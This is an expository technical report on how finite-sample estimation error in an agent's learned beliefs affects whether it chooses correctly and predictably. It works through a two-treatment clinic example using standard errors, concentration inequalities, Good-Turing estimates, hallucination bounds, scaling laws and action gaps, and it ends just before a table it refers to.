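# Estimation Error in an Agent's Learned Beliefs and the Reliability of Its Choices in Familiar Situations

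## Agents that act on learned beliefs

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that selects actions for the sake of their results, such as a doctor, a trading program, or a language model that books flights. To select well, an agent needs some idea of what each action leads to, and it usually has to learn this from limited experience. For example, if a doctor has watched twenty patients take a drug, the share of them who recovered will seldom equal the share who would recover among all similar patients. A gap that arises only because the data were finite is called *estimation error*. Because of this error, an agent that acts on its estimates can choose wrongly even in exactly the kind of situation it learned from, and an observer trying to predict its choices can also be wrong.

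### Beliefs, utilities and policies

Standard thinking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), has it that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what it chooses, though the entry adds that not everyone agrees. Expected utility theory turns this idea into arithmetic. A *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability under that action:

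EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

Here the sum runs over the outcomes o, and Pₐ(o) is the probability of o if the agent takes action a. According to the theory, the agent should take the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has a total of 5 and leaving it has a total of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the chance of rain were 0.4, leaving the umbrella would have a total of 6, and the walker should leave it, even with the same preferences.

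Many theorists read the probabilities in the sum as the agent's own degrees of belief, but the formula also allows them to be the objective chances. An agent that learns chooses by its own probabilities, but its results depend on the true ones, and the two can differ. From here on, a *belief* is a probability that an agent assigns, or acts as if it assigned, to an outcome of an action in a situation. The "as if" matters for machines and animals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps to predict the bear's behaviour without making any claim about what goes on in its head.

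An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) allows this rule to be partly random, and uses a pizza delivery drone to illustrate how a false belief can make a harmless goal dangerous. If the map used by the drone marks a highway as the customer's address, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic.

### Two treatments

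In the example used throughout, an agent must give each patient of a clinic one of two treatments, A or B. Of all such patients, 60 percent would recover on A and 55 percent on B. Recovery has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0, so a treatment's expected utility is its recovery rate, and A is better by 0.05.

The agent does not know these rates. It has a *sample*, which is a finite set of cases from the population. Here the sample is the records of n patients who took A and n who took B, with a lottery deciding who took which. The agent treats the share that recovered on each treatment as the true rate and gives every later patient the treatment with the higher share. If the shares tie, it tosses a coin once to choose the treatment for all later patients. An agent that treats its estimates as the true values is a *plug-in agent*. The later patients come from the same population as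 those in the records, so they are *in-distribution*, meaning that they follow the same distribution of situations as the data the agent learned from. An observer wants to know in advance which treatment the agent will give.

Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, came to the problem of acting on limited data through research planning in Yale's pathology department. He saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide an action that could not wait for more. An agent that must treat the next patient now is in the same position.

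Suppose n is 20, and that 11 patients recovered on A and 13 on B. The forty patients were typical, and the lottery that assigned their treatments was fair. The agent now believes the recovery rates are 0.55 for A and 0.65 for B, so it gives B to everyone. On average, this leads to five fewer recoveries per hundred patients than giving everyone A would.

### Why the choice looks computable

Bellot and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask how much an observer can predict about an agent from its behaviour. They represent both the world and the agent's beliefs about it as structural causal models, which are lists of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from other variables and a hidden source of randomness. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to its own model, which may differ from the model of the world.

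Bellot and colleagues connect the two models by assuming that the agent is *grounded* in its environment, meaning that its beliefs about what follows each available action equal the true probabilities there. In the clinic, a grounded agent would hold probabilities of exactly 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B. An observer who had worked out the true rates could compute the same expected utilities as the agent and predict that it would choose A. This is why Bellot and colleagues call a grounded agent's choice in its training environment predictable in principle. They also require that the recorded behaviour include every action with some positive probability, because otherwise the observer could not work out the effects of the missing actions. Grounding is a sensible starting point for their purpose, which is to study what happens after the environment changes. They think the assumption might be reasonable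 for an agent that learned by reinforcement, by acting in the environment and receiving a score.

Taken literally, though, grounding requires beliefs that exactly match the true probabilities, and no finite amount of learning can be relied on to produce them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who wrote in 1949 that exact knowledge of a probability distribution is "the limit approachable but not attainable by extended observation". In the clinic example, with 20 patients per treatment, the agent is grounded only if exactly 12 recover on A and exactly 11 on B, which happens about 3 times in 100. With 2,000 per treatment, it needs exactly 1,200 and 1,100, and the chance drops to about 3 in 10,000. More data bring the estimates closer to the truth but make an exact match less likely. Bellot and colleagues therefore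 offer a weaker assumption, *approximate grounding*, under which the beliefs need only lie within a stated distance of the true probabilities.

An observer trying to infer an agent's utilities faces a similar gap between what is possible in principle and in practice. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) studies methods for testing whether language models maximise expected utility. It shows that adding choices between gambles with known odds would let an observer with unlimited data determine a model's utilities. At realistic sample sizes, adding these choices brings little of this improvement.

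An agent can still choose correctly without being grounded. One that assigns 0.70 to A and 0.40 to B is badly wrong about both treatments but gives the right one. Exact grounding almost certainly fails, but the prediction fails only when the errors are large enough, and in the right direction, to change which treatment the agent ranks first.

### Four ways for a prediction to fail

Suppose the observer knows the true rates, predicts A, and then watches the agent give B. Estimation error, the subject of this report, is one possible explanation. There are three others, each with a different remedy.

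The agent's data may be of a kind that cannot show which treatment is better, however much of it there is. Suppose that doctors, rather than a lottery, had decided who took each treatment, and that they reserved A for their sicker patients. A's recorded success rate might then settle at 0.50 while B's stayed at 0.55, and a longer record would only make the agent surer of B, even if A were the better treatment. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) analyses the agent's rule under the name "empirical success". Without random assignment, as the sample grows, the probability of a wrong choice goes to zero in some possible states of the world and to one in others. Econometricians call this an identification problem, and solving it takes better data rather than a larger sample. Manski gives the further example of patients whose outcomes nobody recorded, where a bigger study adds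 more missing outcomes along with more patients.

Or the choice itself may be loose. Many language models pick each word partly by lot, to a degree that a setting called temperature controls. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each of their test tasks five times on 15 models, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so every time. Even at temperature zero, rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server can tip a run one way or the other. (Reasoning models kept their makers' default settings, so some of the variation there may be the ordinary lottery.)

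An agent can also fail to act on what it believes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model move through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. They decoded its beliefs about its position from its internal activity, inferred the values it placed on positions from its moves, and measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three cases they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and went that way anyway. Part of the measured loss may reflect errors in the inferred values, which predicted only 45 percent of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four directions.

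Unlike this kind of looseness, estimation error does not vary from run to run. The agent that saw 11 and 13 recoveries gives B to every patient. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails gets the maximum score of 1, as does one that always succeeds. Running the agent again will therefore not expose its estimation error, but retraining it on fresh records might.

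Finally, the environment may have changed. Bellot and colleagues construct a perfectly grounded medical agent whose two treatments have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, so in training it clearly chooses the first. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the world that match on every probability in the training environment now give different success rates, 0.8 and 0.2 under one model and 0.4 and 0.8 under the other. The observer cannot tell which model the agent has learned, and so cannot predict its choice. This example involves no estimation error, whereas in the clinic example the population is unchanged and the agent's beliefs are slightly off.

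### Chance, and what more data would remove

The agent in the clinic faces two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. Even if it knew that A's recovery rate was exactly 0.60, it could not say whether the next patient would recover. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world. The agent can also be uncertain about the rate itself, which is *epistemic* uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses error bars to distinguish the two. An error bar that shrinks as observations accumulate describes the estimate of a rate, while the randomness of each single event stays the same. The two are linked because chance in individual recoveries makes small samples misleading. If everyone recovered on A and nobody on B, one record of each would be enough to correct the agent's beliefs.

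*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) stresses that the line between chance and estimation error depends on what the agent can observe. If the clinic's agent can see each patient's blood pressure, some of what looked like chance may turn out to be a difference between two groups of patients. The agent then has to learn four rates from the same records, so less of its uncertainty comes from chance and more comes from estimation error.

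*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that more data of the same kind does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although many textbooks define it as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. In the paper's example, a fair coin sets a hidden bit. All the training data come from one place, where the results are fresh coin flips unrelated to the bit, but the question concerns a second place, where the result always equals the bit. A single observation from the second place answers the question, which a million from the first would leave at fifty-fifty. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that further sampling reduces and a part that only a different source of data can reduce. Estimation error belongs to the first part. In practice, the two parts are not sharply separated. If only a small fraction of the data comes from the second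 place, n observations are of almost no use until that fraction reaches roughly 1/n.

### Reliability and predictability

An agent is *reliable* to the extent that it chooses the better treatment, and *predictable* to the extent that the observer can name its choice beforehand. Here the relevant probabilities are taken over the samples the agent might have received. With a single patient per treatment, for instance, the probability that only A succeeds is 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27, and the probability that only B succeeds is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22. The treatments tie with the remaining probability of 0.51, in which case the agent chooses with a fair coin, so it chooses A 52.5 percent of the time overall.

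To an observer who knows only the true cure rates, the agent's choice is exactly as predictable as it is reliable, because the observer's best guess is A and A is also the right choice. An observer who also sees the agent's records, "11 and 13", knows that the agent will give B and that this is a mistake. An agent that gave B out of fixed habit would be just as easy to predict and no better for the patients. A choice can also be hard to predict without being wrong. If both treatments cured 60 percent of patients, the agent could not choose badly, but its choice would depend on chance variation in its sample, and an observer without the records could only guess.

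Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" and "predictability" differently. They include consistency, robustness and safety in reliability, and they call an agent predictable when its stated confidence matches its success rate. An agent can meet that standard by succeeding on 80 percent of the tasks where it claims 80 percent confidence, even if an observer has no idea what it will do next.

An observer without the records may have to rely on the agent's past choices, which are also a finite sample. Levine describes a method that recovers an agent's beliefs from the points at which it switches from one treatment to the other as conditions vary. The method assumes unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy. Levine's list of open problems in September 2026 included how many observed choices would be enough without such access.

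## How beliefs are estimated from data and how far off they are

The agent in the clinic estimates each recovery rate by counting. Counting also works for agents that plan over many steps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an action leads from one state to another as the share of sampled attempts that ended in the second state. This estimate is right on average, and simple formulas give its likely error for a particular sample.

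### The error of a share

Score each patient 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. If the true rate is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p), where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

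For treatment A, with p = 0.60, the standard error is 0.069 with 50 patients, 0.035 with 200 and 0.015 with 1,000. Because of the square root, halving it takes four times as many patients. With 20 patients, the standard error is 0.110. The unlucky clinic's recorded shares, 0.55 for A and 0.65 for B, missed the true rates by 0.05 and 0.10. Both errors were smaller than one standard error, which is not unusual.

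The standard error describes a typical miss and depends on p, which the agent does not know. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance of a large miss whatever p may be. Writing p̂ for the observed share,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when an agent can trust its learned model of the world, includes a short proof that limits the chance of a large error in the estimate p̂ of p. The proof uses the fact that a positive quantity is seldom many times larger than its average. Applying this to exp(λ(p̂ − p)), for any positive number λ, shows that the chance of overshooting by t or more is at most the average of that quantity divided by exp(λt). Because the n scores are independent and each lies between 0 and 1, the average is at most exp(λ²/8n). Setting λ = 4nt gives the smallest limit, exp(−2nt²). Counting undershooting as well doubles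 the limit to 2exp(−2nt²).

Turned around, the inequality gives a distance that the error will stay within 95 percent of the time:

| Patients on A | Standard error | Hoeffding's 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.110 | 0.304 |
| 50 | 0.069 | 0.192 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.043 |

The limits are loose. With 200 patients, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the chance of A's share being off by 0.10 or more is at most 3.7 percent, while the actual chance is about 0.5 percent. As Chen and colleagues explain, the inequality uses only the range of the scores, not their variance, which makes it especially loose for rare events. For a side effect that affects 1 patient in 100, Hoeffding's limit on the error with 1,000 patients is still 0.043, over four times the probability itself. *Bernstein's inequality*, which takes the variance into account, gives 0.012 in the form that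 Chen and colleagues use. Another version uses the sample variance instead, so an agent can compute the limit without knowing the true variance.

These formulas assume that patients are independent. Twenty people who caught the same infection on the same ward provide less information than twenty strangers, so the formulas would overstate the agent's accuracy. Related inequalities cover data in which each observation depends on earlier ones, but they also require conditions, mainly that the errors average zero given the past observations.

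### More than two outcomes

A treatment may lead to full recovery, partial recovery, relapse, and so on. The agent then has to learn a whole distribution over D outcomes. One way to measure its error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An event here is any set of outcomes, such as "relapse or death", so there are 2ᴰ of them. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every event and adding up the chances of failure shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

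TV(p̂, p) ≤ √((D ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/2n)

Zhu and colleagues prove their version this way, for all combinations of situation and action at once. Covering m combinations adds only the logarithm of m to the top of the fraction, but the agent needs n samples of each combination, or mn in total. *Optimal Prediction-Augmented Algorithms for Testing Independence of Distributions* (2026) gives a simpler but looser limit, √((D + ln(1/δ))/n).

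With 1,000 samples, ten outcomes and 95 percent confidence, the two limits are 0.073 and 0.114. With a hundred outcomes they grow to 0.19 and 0.32, and bringing the tighter one back to 0.073 would take nearly 7,000 samples. The limits are again larger than the usual error. For ten equally likely outcomes, the average distance at 1,000 samples is about 0.04. An observer who knows how much data an agent had could still use such a limit as the "stated distance" that approximate grounding requires.

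### Starting from a prior

A counting agent that has seen two patients on A, both of whom recovered, believes that A never fails. A Bayesian agent avoids this by starting with a *prior*, a distribution over the possible recovery rates, and updating it on the data. A convenient prior for a rate is the *Beta distribution*, whose density at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. If s of n patients recover, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, so the updated distribution, called the *posterior*, is also a Beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + n − s in place of b. Its mean is (a + s)/(a + b + n).

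For example, setting a = b = 1 makes every rate equally likely at the start. After 11 recoveries among 20 patients on A, the posterior is Beta(12, 10), with a mean of 12/22, or 0.545, and a standard deviation of 0.104, close to the standard error from counting. An agent with good earlier evidence might start from Beta(12, 8), which has a mean of 0.60 and the weight of 20 patients. Its posterior mean after the same data would be 0.575. With a misleading prior of the same weight centred on 0.30, the posterior mean would be 0.425, but after 1,000 patients with 600 recoveries it would be 0.594. A prior can therefore reduce or increase estimation error, and either effect fades as the data grow.

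For D outcomes, the agent can use the *Dirichlet distribution* in the same way. It gives each outcome i a starting weight αᵢ and adds the observed count cᵢ, so its estimate of that outcome's probability is (αᵢ + cᵢ)/(α₁ + … + α_D + n). Starting every weight at 1 gives Laplace's "add one" rule of 1814. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) calls this rule apparently the earliest method of *smoothing*, which moves some probability from observed outcomes to those that have not yet appeared.

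Adding one to each outcome's count works badly when there are very many possible outcomes. If there are a million possible patient profiles and the agent has seen 1,000 patients, the rule gives more than 99 percent of the probability to profiles the agent has not seen, even if those patients had only 50 different profiles among them.

### Why a large data set still holds small samples

With 10,000 records for each treatment, a clinic can estimate A's overall rate with a standard error of only 0.005. But a doctor wants to know how well A works for a particular patient. If each record includes twelve yes-or-no facts about the patient, there are 4,096 possible profiles and an average of 2.4 patients per profile on each treatment. An estimate from two patients has a standard error of about 0.35. A few profiles may account for thousands of records while many have one or none, yet a new patient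 with a rare profile is still in-distribution.

The *Good-Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next profile the agent meets is one it has never seen. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces this problem to the work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Their estimate is the number of profiles that appear exactly once, divided by the number of records. If 1,500 of the 10,000 patients on A have a profile that nobody else in the sample shares, the chance that the next patient's profile is new is about 15 percent.

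One derivation removes a record, treats it as the next patient, and checks whether its profile occurs among the remaining records. The profile is missing exactly when it appeared only once in the data, so repeating the check for every record gives the share of records whose profile appears only once. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) places this derivation in a general setting.

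We can judge the estimate by comparing its expected value with the expected total probability of the unseen profiles. A profile j with probability pⱼ is still unseen after n patients with probability (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ, so the expected unseen probability is Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. The profile appears exactly once with probability npⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n and summing over profiles gives the expected estimate, Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term differs from its counterpart in the first sum by a factor of (1 − pⱼ), which is nearly 1 for rare profiles. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), the estimate is too high on average, but by less than 1/n. The agent can compute it without a list of profiles or any assumption about how common they are.

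The estimate requires independent draws. If a clerk entered every record twice, no profile would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be zero however many profiles were missing. An agent moving through an environment can face a similar problem because it often stays in one state for several steps. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that for such "sticky" sequences over a large set of states, the estimate can stay wrong by a constant amount however long the sequence becomes. Also, no estimator keeps its error small relative to the unseen probability for every distribution. An error of 0.001 is harmless when the unseen probability is 0.15, but it makes the estimate useless when that probability is one in a million.

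### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the Good-Turing estimate to explain why language models state plausible falsehoods. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, where no pattern connects one answer to another. Each question has a single correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible ones and independently of every other question. The training data contain no errors, though they sometimes contain "I don't know" in place of an answer. For any method of learning from N examples, with probability at least 99 percent,

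error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N, and w is the smallest number of wrong answers a question can have (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces any of the responses to which it gives more than a threshold probability and how often those responses occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its training score.

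In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. With all the terms included and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 percent for 100 million training examples and 8 percent for a million. With 10,000 examples, the theorem gives no positive minimum. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate exceeds s by at most 13/√N, so with plenty of data s is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

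In the theorem, errors come from questions that never appeared in the training text. Models can learn facts that appear only once, so the theorem does not claim that they forget them. Those facts matter because their number indicates how many questions never appeared. A calibrated model answers these unseen questions about as often as similar questions are answered in the training text, and when there are 365 possible dates, its guess is nearly always wrong.

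A model can avoid such errors by replying "I don't know" to everything it has not seen, but it then becomes less calibrated. The agent in the clinic can't abstain, because it must give the patient A or B. Many kinds of fact also fall outside the theorem. In the earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as sums.

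Miao and Kearns (2025) later tested this connection in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The increase was less than one for one because miscalibration also rose, as the theory allows. Small fine-tuned language models showed the same tendency on invented biographies, but the relationship varied so much with the model and the data that Miao and Kearns advise against using the bound to calculate the error rate. In one of these models, repeating 5 percent of the training examples ten times near the end of training made the model less calibrated and cut false statements by roughly 40 percent. The same repetition worsened the results in two models of another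 type.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to stop a model from producing false statements. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true, and that true statements are rare. Under that assumption, any model that assigns probability to new statements will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data will not help if it keeps producing new statements.

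This argument depends mostly on the assumption of equal likelihood, which is false in many fields. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the assumption would make scientific discovery practically impossible for any learner. They replace it with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If every statement on the frontier has an even chance of being true, a model should produce as many discoveries as falsehoods there. They then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA, and checked the proposals against answers that became available only after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training on more facts that appeared only once led to more discoveries.

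Recovery rates are more like chemistry than birthdays, because similar patients tend to respond similarly. The theorem on arbitrary facts describes an agent that can learn nothing about one situation from another, which is close to the worst case. Feldman and colleagues analyse a learner between the extremes, which follows a general rule and memorises every exception in its data. It makes no mistakes on its own records, so its training error is zero and does not show how well it will do on new cases. It gets a new case wrong exactly when the case is not in its records and the rule gets it wrong. Suppose that each patient profile has one correct diagnosis, and that the rule misdiagnoses 300 of the 1,500 profiles that appear once among 10,000 records. The estimated error on new patients is then 300/10,000, or 3 percent, although about 15 percent of them will have new profiles. However, the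 agent chose its rule using the same records, so this estimate can be badly wrong if the possible rules are too varied.

### Neural networks as estimators

A neural network does not keep a separate count for each situation. It computes all its beliefs from one set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, so a record of one patient also changes its beliefs about others. This gives it a usable belief about a patient whose profile it has never met. It also means that finite data are no longer the only source of error. The gap between a network's belief and the truth is the sum of three gaps:

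- the gap between the truth and the best belief that any setting of the parameters could express;
- the gap between that best belief and the one that fits the available data best, which is the estimation error;
- the gap between the best fit to the data and the network that training actually produced.

A model may be unable to express the truth, however many records it is fitted to. Suppose A cures 80 percent of patients who have exactly one of two conditions, and 40 percent of those who have both or neither. If the four groups are equally common, the overall rate is still 0.60. A model that can only add a separate contribution for each condition will estimate 0.60 for everybody, which is wrong by 0.20 for every patient. Kalai and colleagues give an example from language. A *trigram model* predicts each word from the two before it, so it cannot use a pronoun at the start of a sentence to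 choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If both kinds of sentence are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time.

Training is imperfect when the parameters could express a better belief and the data would support it, but the training procedure does not find it. Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the data in random order, so two networks with the same design and the same records can end up with different beliefs. Knowing every record is therefore not enough to know exactly what a particular network has learned. In practice, it can be hard to tell which gap caused an error. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. A related model that first reasons at length spelled the word out and correctly counted one. They attributed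 the failure mainly to a poor model rather than missing data, partly because such models take in text as chunks of several letters.

Measurements on large language models separate some of these contributions. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their error on text outside the training set:

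L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is now the number of parameters and D the number of *tokens*, the chunks of text that the model reads. L is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The constant 1.69 is an estimate of the L that would remain even for a perfect model, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula attributes about 0.08 of L to limited size and about 0.16 to limited data. The data term also includes some error from imperfect training, because each additional token also meant slightly more training.

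By this formula, doubling the data removes only 18 percent of the data term. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the published results and obtained an exponent of 0.37, which raises the figure to 23 percent. For a single probability learned by counting, doubling the data would halve the same kind of error. Rare situations may explain the difference. Suppose the kth most common item has a probability proportional to 1/k^1.4. After n draws, an agent has mostly seen the items with probabilities above 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/1.4) of them. The total probability of the rest shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.29), almost exactly the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Real text is more complicated than a list of unrelated items, so the close match may be luck. Still, the example shows how an agent can learn each common thing quickly while its average error falls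 slowly. For the same reason, a low average error is a poor guide to the error in any one rare situation.

### Beliefs formed from the prompt

Training fixes a network's parameters and the beliefs stored in them. A language model can also form beliefs while it runs, from its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. If someone pastes the clinic's forty records into the prompt and asks which treatment is better, the relevant sample is forty patients, even though the model trained on trillions of tokens. What it learned in training acts as a prior. If the model combined this prior with the records perfectly, its estimate for A would have the same kind of error as the Beta posterior above.

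Language models update their beliefs from data well in simple cases. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of flips of a biased coin and compared their predictions with Bayesian updating. The models often started with a poor prior but revised it broadly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining difference from Bayesian predictions came from the prior.

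Language models have done less well on tasks that require more inference. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend flights to a user over several rounds, with a chance to learn the user's preferences from each choice the user made. A Bayesian assistant improved each round, while most of the models improved little after the first. Training the models to imitate the Bayesian assistant improved their performance on this task and on others.

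We can also test whether a model is Bayesian without knowing its prior, because a Bayesian agent's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after the next observation. With the Beta(12, 10) posterior, the agent gives the next patient a 0.545 probability of recovery. A recovery would raise this to 0.565 and a failure would lower it to 0.522, and the average of the two, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.545. Falck and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violated this condition, and that their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should.

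These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. A simpler remedy is for an agent that can write and run code to count the records exactly. This removes errors in the updating but not the error from having only forty patients.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

How small could an agent's errors be if it had unlimited computing power? The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every computable rule for generating a sequence of zeros and ones, such as recoveries and failures. It gives each rule a prior weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the rule's probabilities, and it updates these weights by Bayes' rule. Let mₜ be the predictor's probability that the next symbol at step t is 1, and pₜ the true probability. If some program of length K computes the true probabilities, then

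Σ E[(mₜ − pₜ)²] ≤ (K ln 2)/2

where the sum runs over all steps, without end, and E is the average over the sequences that the true rule might produce.

The predictor's probability for a whole sequence is a weighted sum over all the rules, so it is never smaller than 2^(−K) times the true probability. Its total score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is therefore at most K ln 2 below the true rule's, however long the sequence. At each step, the squared error in the probability is at most half the expected shortfall in score, which gives the limit above.

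For a rule that takes 100 bits to write, the expected total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor is at most about 35. The expected number of its predictions that miss the true probability by 0.10 or more is therefore at most about 3,500, however many it makes. By contrast, the expected total squared error of an agent that counts recoveries on A grows without limit, because it is the sum of 0.24/n over all n. But that sum grows so slowly that it would take more than 10^60 patients to exceed 35. Also, nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because no program can carry out its sum over all rules or compute K in general.

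Even for the ideal predictor, the limit applies only to the total error, so any single prediction can be wrong. Errors often come early, when there is little data, but they can come at any point. A simple rule may behave one way for a million steps and then change. After a million nearly perfect predictions, the predictor can be badly wrong at the change without exceeding the limit. The limit also covers only the sequence that the predictor observes. If an agent always gives A, its predictions about A may become excellent while its belief about B remains little better than its prior.

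## When an error in belief changes the choice

An estimation error harms the clinic's patients only if it reverses the order of the treatments. The more the treatments actually differ in effectiveness, the larger the error must be to reverse their order.

### Half the action gap

The *action gap* in a situation is the difference in true expected value between the best action and the next best. In the clinic it is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. If both of the agent's estimates are off by less than half of that, or 0.025, the agent puts A's rate above 0.575 and B's below it, and so gives A. With any number of actions, a plug-in agent chooses the best one if every estimate is off by less than half the gap. Farahmand (2011) points out in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* that once the error is below this threshold, its size has no effect on the quality of the choice.

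An agent with larger errors may still choose well. With two treatments, it chooses wrongly only when it overrates B relative to A by more than the true gap between them. In the unlucky clinic, it rated B too high by 0.10 and A too low by 0.05, a total of 0.15, which is three times the gap. If it had rated both too high by 0.15, with A at 0.75 and B at 0.70, it would have given A. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, explain that agents often act well on poor estimates because they use the estimates only to compare actions. An error therefore does little harm if it doesn't change the comparison, or if it concerns a clearly bad action or a situation that rarely comes up.

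The overall accuracy of an agent's beliefs is therefore a poor guide to how well it chooses. Zhu and colleagues construct two extreme cases. In one, the first action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second slightly less often, but the agent believes the second succeeds slightly more than half the time. An error of 0.001 is enough to make it choose wrongly if the second action's true probability is 0.4995 and the agent believes it is 0.5005. In the other case, each action also determines some feature of the outcome that doesn't affect utility, and the agent is always wrong about that feature. It might believe, for example, that both pills turn the tongue blue when neither does. The total variation distance between its beliefs and the truth is then 1, the largest possible, but it values every action correctly.

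The same beliefs can also be good enough for one comparison and useless for another. Zhu and colleagues describe three actions. The first has a success rate of 0.25, the second has a rate very close to that, and the third has a rate of 0.75. An agent with roughly correct beliefs can safely prefer the third action to the first, but it has no good grounds for preferring the second to the first.

### The probability of a wrong choice

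How often does sampling error reverse the order? Let s be the standard error of the difference between the two estimated rates. The samples are independent, so their variances add:

s = √((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45)/n) = 0.698/√n

Each estimated rate is an average over n patients, so the difference between them, A's minus B's, roughly follows a normal distribution. Its mean is the gap and its standard deviation is s. The agent gives B when the difference comes out below zero, which is gap/s standard deviations below the mean. Therefore

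P(wrong choice) ≈ Φ(−gap/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The approximation is good even where one would not expect it to be. With a single patient per treatment it gives 47.1 percent, and the exact figure is 47.5.

The table applies the formula to the clinic. Its last two columns concern the cost of wrong choices, which comes up below.

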